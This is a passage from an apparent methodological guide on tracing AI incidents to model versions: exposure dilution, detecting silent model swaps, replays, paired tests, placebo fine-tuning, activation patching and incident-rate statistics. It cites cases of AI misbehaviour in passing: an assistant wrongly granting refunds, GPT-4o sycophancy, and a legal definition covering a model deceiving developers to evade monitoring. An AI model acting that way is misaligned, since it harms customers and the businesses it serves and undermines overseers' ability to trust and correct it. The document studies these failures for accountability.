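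Dividing by *r* gives the ratio that someone who only knows the release date would calculate:

observed ratio = 1 + *e* × (RR − 1)

The shop from earlier has 10 improper refunds per 10,000 chats under the old model and 30 under the new one. If the provider sends 16% of chats to the new model, the shop sees 0.84 × 10 + 0.16 × 30 = 13.2 incidents per 10,000 chats, a rate ratio of 1.32 instead of 3. The formula also works for a faulty server. Anthropic didn't publish a rate ratio for its misrouted requests, but the table shows how its exposure shares would dilute a ratio of 3.

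| Misrouted Sonnet 4 requests | Exposure share | Observed ratio if the true ratio is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst hour, 31 August | 16% | 1.32 |
| From 5 August | 0.8% | 1.016 |
| Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 1.0036 |
| Vertex AI | under 0.0004% | under 1.00001 |

A rise of 1.6% would be very hard to detect even with 10,000 incidents in each period, because chance alone would produce a shift at least that large about a quarter of the time. So a flat incident rate after a release is weak evidence that the new version is safe, unless the organisation knows that this version answered most of the requests.

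An investigator who knows *e* can work backwards:

RR = 1 + (observed ratio − 1) / *e*

However, dividing by the exposure share magnifies any error in the observed ratio. If that ratio is wrong by 0.05, the estimate of RR is wrong by about 0.3 when the exposure share is 16%, and by more than 6 when it is 0.8%. The exposure share must also use the same unit as the incident rate. Anyone counting incidents per message should not use the 30% of Claude Code users who had at least one misrouted message as the exposure share, because most of those users' messages may have gone to the right place.

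The formula also assumes that risky and harmless requests are equally likely to reach the new version. A load balancer may come close to that, but OpenAI's router and Anthropic's classifiers select requests by their content. If the new model answers every refund dispute and nothing else, it may handle only 16% of the shop's chats, but when all improper refunds come from disputes, the observed ratio is still the full 3. The formula should therefore use the new version's share of the requests that could lead to an incident, which may be far from its share of all traffic.

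Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by only 1.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 10.8 points on another coding test. Hua attributes the small lead largely to the one-fifth of runs that fell back to Opus 4.8. But if those runs did as well as ordinary Opus 4.8 runs, the other four-fifths must have led by only 1.6 / 0.8 = 2 points. Fallback could largely explain the small lead only if something else also happened, such as refusals falling on tasks where Fable 5 would have been far ahead, or runs losing ground when the model changed midway.

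### Resellers that substitute another model

Many developers buy access through an intermediary, which may save money by passing requests to a cheaper model than the one they asked for. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial gateways, which sell access to several companies' models through one account. They trained classifiers to recognise 24 models from their answers to 55 questions, using features such as accuracy and the number of reasoning steps. The classifiers attributed 97% of the official GPT-5 replies to GPT-5. On the gateways, the figure ranged from 13% to 97%.

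Lin and colleagues also checked system_fingerprint, a field that some APIs attach to each reply and that typically changes when the provider replaces the model. In a 25-turn conversation with GPT-4o, the official API returned a single value, while one gateway returned four and lost track of facts from earlier in the conversation. The researchers think the gateway may have switched models partway through or shortened the conversation history to save money.

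In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied services that resell access to AI models in places where the official companies don't offer it. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers and tested three of the services closely. Of the 24 combinations of service and model, 11 failed an identity check. The model that two services sold as "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. On six set-ups where the researchers knew the true model, the check wrongly flagged 3% of genuine models and missed 5% of substitutions, so its errors are unlikely to explain so many failures.

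A model that passes the check can still behave differently than it does on the developer's own API. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three services, but its accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37% at each of them, compared with 83.82% on Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish why. An incident report that names a model bought through a reseller is therefore weak evidence about that model, even when the model's identity has been confirmed.

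### Detecting a silent swap from outside

An outsider who suspects a swap can collect replies before and after the suspected date and test whether they come from the same distribution. Individual replies are no use for this, because models normally choose among possible next tokens at random. Some APIs, however, also return the log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) that the model gave to its most likely next tokens, and these contain much more information than the reply itself. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a cheap test on them:

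1. Send the same short prompt *N* times, and ask for one token of output with its log probabilities. The researchers used the single letter "x", and 10 samples on each side in their benchmark.
2. Do the same after the suspected change.
3. For each token that appears in either set, calculate its average log probability before and after. If a reply doesn't list a token, use the lowest value in that reply.
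4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens. Call the result *S*.
5. Mix the 2*N* replies together, deal them at random into two groups of *N*, and calculate *S* again. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times.
6. Count how often the shuffled *S* is at least as large as the real one. That fraction is the p-value. If it is below a threshold chosen in advance, such as 0.01, conclude that something changed.

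Suppose three tokens had average log probabilities of −1.0, −2.0 and −3.0 before the date, and −1.4, −1.9 and −3.1 after it. The absolute differences are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, so their average, *S*, is 0.2. If 4 of 1,000 shuffles give 0.2 or more, the p-value is 0.004. The test needs the shuffling because log probabilities vary between identical requests even when the model hasn't changed, for instance depending on the other requests the server is handling.

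In laboratory tests, the method could detect a change in a model after a single step of extra training. The researchers then used it, with a stricter threshold, to check 189 endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, so most of the 37 remain unconfirmed. The method also works only with APIs that return log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned them.

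The monitoring that caught Together's redirection avoids that limit. It works by finding prompts that give two different answers even with the randomness setting at its minimum, because two tokens are almost tied for first place. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the prompt starts to give only one answer. Over 23 days, daily checks of about 15 requests each found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints.

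Both methods work well for detecting that an endpoint has changed for everyone. A provider that diverts only some requests is harder to catch. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) treats this as an evasion strategy in which each request goes to the substitute with some probability, the same mixture as in the dilution formula. It recommends testing with prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so that the provider can't recognise the test and send it to the real model.

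The latest results on partial substitution come from Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), who published *API-TAIL*, a company preprint, in October. They run the advertised model on their own computers and measure how improbable each of the API's replies is under it. After adjusting for differences that affect all the replies, such as the provider's randomness setting, they count the replies that are still extreme outliers. The endpoint fails the test if it has more outliers than honest ways of running the model would produce.

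On 26 endpoints that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request type. It did much worse when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, catching 10% substitution only 33% to 42% of the time on short replies. On longer replies from the developer's own platform, it almost never caught the substitution, even when the old release answered a quarter of requests. This is almost exactly the situation when a provider leaves some users on last month's version, so a negative result is weak evidence of which of two neighbouring versions answered. A sample of 200 requests would also have been too small to find Anthropic's early fault, which at 0.8% would have affected only one or two of them.

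A positive result can also mislead. In 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with longer ones, the test flagged one provider that adds its own system prompt but may have been running exactly the advertised weights. Chauvin and colleagues likewise say that log probabilities can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. An alarm therefore provides a date for the change record, but finding the cause takes other evidence.

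The two tracking methods compare an endpoint with samples from before the change, and API-TAIL requires a copy of the model. Someone who starts after an incident with a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, usually has neither and must rely on the deployer's saved responses and the provider's routing logs. They should request logs that show the exact snapshot, the group of servers and any fallback for every message in the conversation, since routing can change between messages.

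## Running the same tests on the old and the new version

Once the logs show which version answered, an investigator can run the same inputs through the old version and the new one. Live records are harder to compare because the two versions handle different customers in different weeks. If the prompt, tools and settings also stay the same in the test, a difference in failure rates too large to be chance comes from the model.

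### Replaying an incident

A replay runs the recorded inputs of an incident again on a chosen version. Suppose the shop's assistant refunded a customer $400 for a lamp that she never sent back, a week after the provider switched models. To find out whether the old model would have been less likely to pay, the investigator would:

1. Recover everything the model had received by the moment it paid: the system prompt, the customer's messages, its own earlier replies, the results of order look-ups and any stored memories.
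2. Copy the settings, including the reasoning level, the limit on reply length and the randomness setting.
3. Replace the live tools with recorded ones. The real order record now shows a refund, and the test must not pay out any more money.
4. Call both versions by their snapshot names, never by an alias.
5. Run each version many times, then run the old version again as a separate batch.
6. Mark each run as a failure or not, using a rule written beforehand, without knowing which version produced it.
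7. Compare the failure rates and calculate the uncertainty in the difference.

Suppose the old version wrongly pays in 12 of 60 runs and the new one in 36 of 60, for failure rates of 20% and 60%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 24 to 56 points. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls running the old version twice a null test and compares it to checking whether a scale gives the same reading twice for the same object. If two batches from the old version differ by 15 points, a 15-point gap between the versions is very weak evidence that the versions differ.

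Kaplan's main experiment shows why the settings in step 2 matter. He used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before it answers, and trained copies of it on medical advice, varying how much of the advice was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, copies whose training advice was up to three-quarters harmful behaved like a copy trained only on correct advice, and a shift appeared only at 90%. With reasoning off, the behavior of the same copies shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. If a deployer had turned reasoning off, a replay with reasoning on, the default, could wrongly clear the new version.

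The software around the model also affects the results. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compared the same GPT models in two set-ups, OpenAI's own coding tool and a bare command line. The models always scored higher in OpenAI's tool, by margins ranging from 4% for GPT-5.4 to 25% for GPT-5. A replay of a coding incident therefore has to run in the same tool as the original.

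Outsiders often cannot recover all this. Ezell and colleagues note that public incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which usually omit sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning. They recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools, and give them to investigators on request. Testing both versions also requires the provider to still serve them.

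Serving faults can also appear and disappear while the snapshot name stays the same. Willison recorded one in August 2025 that degraded some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours. Someone who reran the prompt behind a bad answer a week later would have been testing the system after the fault had ended, and might have concluded that the user was mistaken.

Some faults need conditions that a replay leaves out. Anthropic says the change that caused the idle-session bug in Claude Code passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and everyday use by its own staff. Replaying the conversation in a fresh session would not have triggered the bug either. Replays also hold the user's side of the conversation fixed. If the old version had refused the refund, the customer might have argued for another ten messages and got it anyway, but those messages would not be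 in the recording. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Kaplan found that his most test-like questions showed as much change as the others, but he could not rule out that this had affected his results.

### Three OpenAI models in the same conversations

Scripted conversations don't require logs, so outsiders can use them while the provider still serves both versions. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, and thousands of users protested under #keep4o, saying that newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* while GPT-4o was still available through the API.

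A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios, eight about mental health and six about AI companionship, with ten user messages in each. The researchers ran every scenario five times on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, with the same short system prompt and settings, which gave 2,100 replies. They had not planned to test o4-mini, but a configuration error put it in GPT-4o's place and they kept the results. A language model judge scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six dimensions and combined the scores into a weighted overall score.

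| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | under 0.001 |
| Overall | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 | 0.582 |

The newer models recognised danger more often, but also gave more advice that the judge thought should come from a professional. These shifts largely cancelled out in the overall score. Kaplan also found, with a preliminary set of questions, that individual traits changed while the overall score stayed flat. An investigator should therefore choose the measure that matches the incident. Based on these results, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5-mini would lead to fewer missed crises and more incidents of unsafe advice.

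Averages over a whole conversation also hid the worst replies. In one scenario, a 17-year-old discloses self-harm. GPT-4o averaged 6.76 on crisis detection over the conversation but only 3.6 in the second and third replies, where it missed the crisis in two of five runs. GPT-5-mini averaged at least 7.8 on every turn. Five runs per model is a small sample, and the researchers singled out this scenario after seeing the results, so the finding should be tested again with more runs.

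A p-value of 0.115 doesn't prove that empathy stayed the same. The published averages and spreads put GPT-5-mini's empathy score 0.10 above GPT-4o's, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.13 to 0.33 for the difference. This rules out a large fall in the judge's score. But the median was 9 out of 10 for every model, which leaves little room for a judge to tell good replies from excellent ones. The calculation also assumes that five runs of the same scenario are independent, so the interval is probably too narrow for emotional conversations in general.

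The judge is a larger worry. It belongs to a company that the first author founded, and nobody has yet compared its scores with those of human clinicians. Kaplan argues that an imperfect judge can still detect change if its biases are the same for both versions, because they cancel out. They may not cancel here if, for example, the judge rewards a phrase such as "please talk to your doctor" and GPT-4o uses it more often, since that would raise GPT-4o's score more. The researchers acknowledge that judges of this kind are sensitive to apologetic wording. An investigator can check for such bias by having people score a sample of replies from each version without knowing which is which.

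GPT-5-mini is also an imperfect stand-in for the models the protesters received. Keeman and Keeman chose it as the least capable fifth-generation model that free ChatGPT users would get. But OpenAI had temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying users after the first protests, and those users probably moved on to larger models. The GPT-4o snapshot dated from August 2024, so it may not match the GPT-4o that ChatGPT users had by 2026. The test also left out ChatGPT's system prompt, memory and routing. It is therefore good evidence about how three snapshots differ under a neutral prompt, but much weaker evidence about why users felt a loss.

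Keeman and Keeman knew which qualities they wanted to measure, but after an unexpected incident, investigators may not know what to look for. OpenAI, for example, had no deployment test for sycophancy in April 2025. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding unexpected differences. The old and the changed model answer the same prompts, and a third model proposes descriptions of how their replies differ. Another model then uses each description to score new replies without being told which model wrote them, and the researchers keep only the descriptions that pass a statistical test. They tried this on a Gemini model secretly instructed to adopt one of 36 personas, and the method identified the persona in every run. It can find only differences that the prompts bring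 out, so an investigator should include prompts like those in the incident.

### Tracking a service over time

Benchmark tracking means giving a service the same tasks at intervals and looking for changes in its score. The best-known early example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 became much better at the same task. Both models made more formatting mistakes in code in June.

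Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse, but critics replied that a model's behaviour can change without it losing ability. A model may write the same correct program as before but add formatting around it, so that a test which runs the reply exactly as written fails. On yes-or-no questions, a model that doesn't do the calculation can gain or lose many points by switching its usual guess. To test for lost ability, an investigator would strip out the formatting, reword the questions and include equal numbers with "yes" and "no" as the right answer. The distinction matters less for attributing an incident. If a shop's software crashes because the new version formats its replies differently, the version change caused the crash, whether or not the model lost any ability.

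Tracking also picks up changes to a model whose API name stays the same. According to Kaplan, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Several people now run trackers for coding agents. *Introducing: Code Canary* (Benenson, 2026) explains that these appeal to programmers because, when an agent performs badly, they can't easily tell whether the model has declined or the task is just hard. The company MarginLab runs Claude Code every day on 50 programming tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark in which agents have to change real software. According to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, the aim is to detect statistically significant declines. The tracker always uses the latest release of Claude Code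 and the strongest model. This matches what users get, but when the score drops, the model and the software around it may both have changed.

The tracker may have helped to expose one fault of this kind. In late January 2026, a member of the Claude Code team thanked people for the report in a public discussion of the tracker, and said that a fault in the surrounding software had begun on 26 January and been rolled back on 28 January. The cause was therefore in the deployment, which no one could have determined from the daily score alone. In the same discussion, a co-author of the original SWE-bench benchmark objected that running 50 tasks once a day would make the score vary a lot by chance.

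### How many runs a comparison needs

The co-author's objection follows from a standard formula. To detect a drop of *d* in a pass rate of about *p*, comparing two versions on independent runs, each version needs about:

n ≈ 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. With a pass rate of 55% and a 3-point drop, the formula gives 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 × 7.84 / 0.0009, or about 4,300 runs per version. Because the drop is squared, detecting one half as large takes four times as many runs.

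| Drop in a 55% pass rate | Runs needed per version | Days at 50 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 8 |
| 5 points | 1,550 | 31 |
| 3 points | 4,300 | 86 |
| 1 point | 38,800 | 776 |

MarginLab's own thresholds look more generous. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that a change has to reach about 13.8% to count as significant with 50 tasks, 4.8% with 350 and 2.3% with 1,400. The formula requires about 200 runs per version to detect a 13.8-point drop, four times as many as the 50 in a day's run. A factor of two arises because the 13.8-point threshold follows from treating the earlier pass rate as exactly known, when it is also an estimate. The other factor of two arises because a threshold controls only false alarms. If the true drop is exactly 13.8 points, the measured drop will fall short of the threshold about half the time.

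Based on these numbers, a tracker of this size would have missed two of the three problems from spring 2026. Anthropic's brevity instruction, which lowered scores by about 3% on one internal evaluation, was live for four days, long enough for only about 200 runs. The bug in idle sessions would not have appeared in tasks that run from start to finish without a break. The lower default reasoning effort lasted more than a month, long enough for about 1,700 runs, so a tracker that used the default setting might have caught a drop of several points.

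Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number of runs. Much of the variation in a pass rate comes from the tasks, because some are easy for both versions and some are beyond both. In a paired test, only the tasks on which the versions disagree affect the comparison. If *q* is the share of such tasks, the number of tasks needed is about:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*q* − *d*²) / *d*²

Suppose the old version alone solves 9% of the tasks and the new version alone solves 6%. The drop is still 3 points, but *q* is 0.15, so 1,300 tasks are enough. If the two versions' results were unrelated, they would differ on about half the tasks and the formula would give 4,300 again. Random variation also limits the benefit, because even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same task. In Chen, Zaharia and Zou's tests, as Kaplan reports them, this happened 2.8% of the time for one model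 and 7.0% for the other.

Repeating a few tasks many times is a poor substitute for having many tasks. Running 50 tasks 86 times also gives 4,300 runs, but they measure performance on those 50 tasks very precisely and provide little information about coding in general. Kaplan writes six paraphrases of each question and treats the question, not the paraphrase, as the independent unit. He cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations understate their standard errors by 40 to 60%.

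Replays of incidents need far fewer runs than simulations of ordinary chats because they start where failure is likely. Detecting a rise in improper refunds from 10 to 30 per 10,000 ordinary chats takes about 7,800 simulated chats per version. The lamp case, with failure rates of 20% and 60%, would need about 24 runs per version. However, the investigator picked that chat because the new version had failed on it, which biases the comparison against the new version. So the test set should also include incidents from before the switch, when the old version failed.

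### Placebo training and activation patching

A paired test can show that the new version behaves differently without showing what in its training caused the change. Extra training can alter a model's behaviour even when the material is harmless. When the weights are open, researchers can check for this with a placebo fine-tune. They give the old version the same kind and amount of extra training as the new one received, but replace the suspect material with something harmless.

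In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on different versions of a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They trained one copy on harmful medical advice that played down symptoms, and a placebo copy on correct medical advice. They gave each model 93 descriptions of urgent medical problems and counted how often it recommended urgent care.

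The original model recommended urgent care in 29.0% of cases. The harmful training cut this to 10.8%, while the placebo copy reached 36.6%, a rise that was not statistically significant. The gap between the two trained copies was 25.8 points (95% interval 14.0 to 37.6). Since the copies differed only in the quality of the advice they had trained on, the harmful advice caused the drop, not medical training in general.

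Ciaperoni and colleagues then looked for where in the network the change had happened. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each passing a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Activation patching copies the activations at a single layer from one model into another while the second model is writing. If this restores the old behaviour, the patched layer carries at least part of the change. They patched layer 22 of 24, where the two models' activations differed most.

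| Model | Recommended urgent care |
|---|---|
| Original | 29.0% |
| Harmful training | 10.8% |
| Harmful training, original's activations at layer 22 | 22.6% |
| Harmful training, original's activations at layer 3 | 7.5% |
| Original, harmful copy's activations at layer 22 | 10.8% |

Patching layer 22 reversed about two-thirds of the drop, and patching an early layer as a control reversed none of it. Patching in the other direction reproduced the whole drop in the original model. These results are strong evidence that the change runs through that late layer. The size of the recovery depended on the measure. A language model rated the patched model's replies slightly safer than the original's, but a count based on matching key phrases found that the patched model still recommended urgent care clearly less often. In larger models, the layer that mattered was sometimes in a different place,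 so an investigator can't assume it will be the same in another model.

A placebo can also prevent a wrong attribution. In a second experiment, the researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B with two fine-tuned copies, using only the models' replies. Adding the words "but it's probably something serious" to each description made the original model recommend urgent care more often, but barely changed the recommendations of the copy trained on harmful medical advice. Someone comparing only these two models would have blamed the medical training for the lost sensitivity. But the phrase also had little effect on a placebo copy trained on creative writing, and the difference between the copies was only 3.2 points. With 93 cases, the interval around that difference was −12.9 to 7.5, so a moderate effect of the medical training remains possible.

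Both methods are hard for outsiders to apply to the incidents described so far, because only OpenAI can retrain GPT-4o and only Anthropic can read Claude's activations. Ciaperoni and colleagues propose that the provider record the results of such tests in a "transition report" before it releases an update, which an investigator could then use to explain a later incident. For GPT-4o in April 2025, the useful placebo would have been a copy given the same update without the new reward signal from users' ratings.

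## Counting incidents before and after the change

Testing both versions can show that the new model approves more improper refunds when it gets the opportunity. Whether more customers received such refunds also depends on how often the opportunity arose and how often the shop's staff stepped in. To find out, an investigator has to count incidents before and after the change and divide each count by the amount of use for that period. Public sources usually lack usage figures and often lack the model version.

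### Where the counts come from

Most outsiders start with public databases. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, which covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, both accept submissions from the public. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects incidents from news articles. None of these databases has access to a product's logs, so they miss any harm that nobody writes about.

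Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, drew up a standard list of fields and checked which of them AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database already had. Neither had a field for the application's version, the severity of the incident or its cause. The AI Incident Database also lacked a field for the application's name, though it had fields for the companies alleged to have developed and deployed it. The comparison dates from around September 2024, so both may have added fields since. An investigator can sometimes find the version in the linked news reports, but an article that mentions only "ChatGPT" could be about any of several models.

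| Source | Model version | Main problem for a before-and-after count |
|---|---|---|
| Public databases | No field for it in AIAAIC or the AI Incident Database (2024) | Press coverage largely determines what gets in |
| Company disclosures | Named if the company chooses | The company decides which incidents to publish |
| Reports to regulators | The EU's template asks for software and firmware versions | Only severe events qualify |
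| Court cases | Known if the evidence includes it | Cases are few, and people file them long after the harm |
| Forum posts | Usually only the company or product | The number of posts jumps when a new model comes out |

Developers have the best data for counting incidents. Ezell and colleagues point out that they hold the logs and full documentation of their own systems but have poor incentives to share what they find. Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity exercises was unusual in reporting both the number of incidents and the amount of use, with three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 2 per 100,000. To compare incident rates across Anthropic's models, an outsider would also need the number of runs for each model.

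Logs also expire. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to store business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation. If the press reports a harm three months later, the record of which version answered may be gone. A company's own count also depends partly on people noticing problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents.

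*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects publicly reported failures of AI agents, lists uses that its data does not support, including estimating how common failures are, ranking vendors, and making causal claims about autonomy or controls. Attributing a change in the number of entries after a release to the new model would require estimating how common failures were before and after it, and making a causal claim that is no better supported than those about autonomy or controls. The registry is still useful for finding cases to replay.

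### Forms that ask for the version

Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to give the exact version so that investigators can group incidents caused by the same system and reconstruct each one. For reconstruction, they also ask for settings such as temperature, which controls how random the replies are. An investigator who also had the developer's change log could assign each incident to a version and then look up what else had changed.

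Sidhu and colleagues turned similar ideas into a draft report form in 2026. The reporter must give the model's name and version for each system that may have contributed. The form also asks for the dates when the incident started, when somebody detected it and when the system returned to normal, and whether each date is known, estimated or unknown. The suspected causes include separate boxes for "model issue", "system issue" and "deployment context", and a reporter can tick more than one.

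This form would make version comparisons much easier, but it has two weaknesses for this purpose. Reporters can mark a date as uncertain but not a model version, although a user may know only the name on the screen, which can be wrong when the product switches models automatically. The deployment question prompts reporters to describe the system's autonomy and its connections to other tools, but not its system prompt, so a mixed change like the one in Claude Code on 16 April 2026 could look like a change of model only.

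Mandatory rules cover a much narrower set of events. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", such as a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is 2 days for such a disruption, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's report template identifies the product by its number in an EU database, its serial or batch number, and its software and firmware versions. This is more detail than the public databases collect, but a company's software version may stay the same when an alias moves to a new model.

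California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include deaths or injuries caused by losing control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. Most of the failures described so far, including the shop's improper refunds, would not qualify under any of these laws. Even if every developer complied, there would be too few reports about any one product for a before-and-after comparison.

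### From counts to a rate ratio

Suppose that a chatbot's users report 12 incidents in the three months before a new version and 30 in the three months after. The raw count is 2.5 times as high, but the product may also have grown. If there were 40 million sessions before the change and 50 million after it, the rates are:

12 / 40 = 0.30 incidents per million sessions

30 / 50 = 0.60 incidents per million sessions

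The rate ratio (RR) is 0.60 / 0.30 = 2.0. Small counts vary a lot by chance, so the ratio needs an interval. With *a* incidents before and *b* after, the usual 95% interval is:

exp(ln RR ± 1.96 √(1/*a* + 1/*b*))

1. Add the reciprocals of the counts: 1/12 + 1/30 = 0.117.
2. Take the square root, 0.342, and multiply by 1.96 to get 0.669.
3. Subtract this from ln 2.0 = 0.693, and add it, to get 0.024 and 1.363.
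4. Convert back with the exponential function, which gives 1.02 and 3.91.

The data are compatible with anything from almost no change to a nearly fourfold rise. The ends of the interval are the ratio divided and multiplied by about 1.95, whatever the number of sessions, because the formula treats that number as exactly known. The interval's width relative to the ratio depends only on the incident counts, so having billions of sessions doesn't make an estimate based on 12 incidents more precise. If a database had picked up half of the incidents on each side, 6 and 15, the ratio would still be 2.0 but the interval would run from 0.78 to 5.15.

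The formula also assumes that incidents happen independently. One faulty server or one trick that spreads on social media can cause several incidents, and then the true uncertainty is larger than the formula suggests. The formula fails if either count is zero and is unreliable if either is very small.

Outsiders often lack the denominator for an incident rate, because they rarely know how many sessions a chatbot had in a given month, let alone how many each version handled. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses substitutes for usage. For self-driving cars, it uses the autonomous miles recorded by California's Department of Motor Vehicles, though mileage is not always available, as a later section explains for Tesla. For deepfakes, it estimates the number of people with the software from the stars that users give to major open-source projects on GitHub, reduced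 over time to allow for abandoned tools.

Stars measure interest rather than use, so that estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor. A proxy for total use also doesn't show how much each version was used. If the old version still answers some requests after the release, the ratio understates the difference between versions, as in the dilution formula for exposure shares.

An investigator who can only guess the denominator can still work out how much the conclusion depends on it. The table keeps the counts at 12 and 30 and the earlier sessions at 40 million. The last column assumes that press coverage of the new model made each incident 1.5 times as likely to be reported as before.

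| Sessions after the change | Rate ratio (95% interval) | If reporting was 1.5 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 2.5 (1.28 to 4.88) | 1.67 (0.85 to 3.26) |
| 50 million | 2.0 (1.02 to 3.91) | 1.33 (0.68 to 2.60) |
| 80 million | 1.25 (0.64 to 2.44) | 0.83 (0.43 to 1.63) |
| 100 million | 1.0 (0.51 to 1.95) | 0.67 (0.34 to 1.30) |

Correcting for reporting means dividing the ratio and both ends of its interval by 1.5. With 50 million sessions, the ratio drops from 2.0 to 1.33, and the interval becomes 0.68 to 2.60, which extends below 1 and so includes a fall. The interval is still too narrow, because the calculation treats the correction factor as certain when it is usually a guess.

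The lower end of the original interval is 1.02, so a rise of less than 3% in people's willingness to report would bring it down to 1. Explaining the whole doubling in incidents would require reporting to double too. The evidence for any increase in incidents is therefore very fragile, although the best estimate would stay above 1 after a moderate change in reporting.

### Errors that a release can introduce

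An error that affects both periods equally cancels out of the ratio. Errors that change when the version changes matter most, and a release can cause several.

More people look for faults after a launch. Journalists test the new model, users compare it with the old one, and failures that people would have ignored a month earlier become news. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* includes Google search trends in its statistical model to help distinguish a rise in risk from a rise in attention. This only partly solves the problem, because serious incidents also lead people to search.

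A deployer can avoid the problem by drawing random samples of sessions from both periods and having reviewers check them without knowing the dates. This works for the shop, which has 10 or more improper refunds per 10,000 chats, but it's impractical when there are only 0.3 incidents per million sessions.

**Recent counts are incomplete** because reports can arrive days or months after the event, so the latest period looks safer than it was. If only 60% of the 30 later incidents had been reported when the investigator counted, the count would be 18 and the ratio 1.2 instead of 2.0. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* estimates the distribution of past delays and uses it to scale up recent counts, a technique called nowcasting. A simpler remedy is to give both periods the same follow-up, for example by counting only incidents reported within 30 days of the event. This works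 only if the typical delay stays the same, and publicity may shorten it.

Incidents are dated by publication, so one that happened under the old version may be counted after the release if the press reports it late. Lawsuits cause the longest delays. If 4 of the 12 earlier incidents had been published after the switch, the counts would become 8 and 34 and the ratio would rise to 3.4. Missing reports lower the ratio, but an investigator can't assume that the two effects cancel out.

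*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) pools 1,901 incidents from the three databases and assigns later lawsuits, fines, investigations and recalls to the original incident. A version comparison should do the same and date each incident by when the harm occurred.

**Monitoring may change along with the model.** In their guidelines, Sidhu and colleagues recommend recalibrating alert thresholds after a model update. This is sensible for safety because an alarm tuned to the old model may miss the new one's failures, but recalibration, like a stricter filter, can change the incident count by itself. A deployer can solve this by running the old thresholds alongside the new ones for a few weeks, or by applying the new ones to stored logs from before the update.

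**The definition changes.** A company that starts recording near misses when it launches a new model will count more incidents even if the model is no worse. Databases also differ in scope. Agarwal and Nene object that AIAAIC lists smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre, which no AI application caused. Combining databases with broad and narrow definitions creates a false trend if their shares of the total change. An investigator should write one definition, apply it to every record in both periods, and hide the dates from the people classifying the records.

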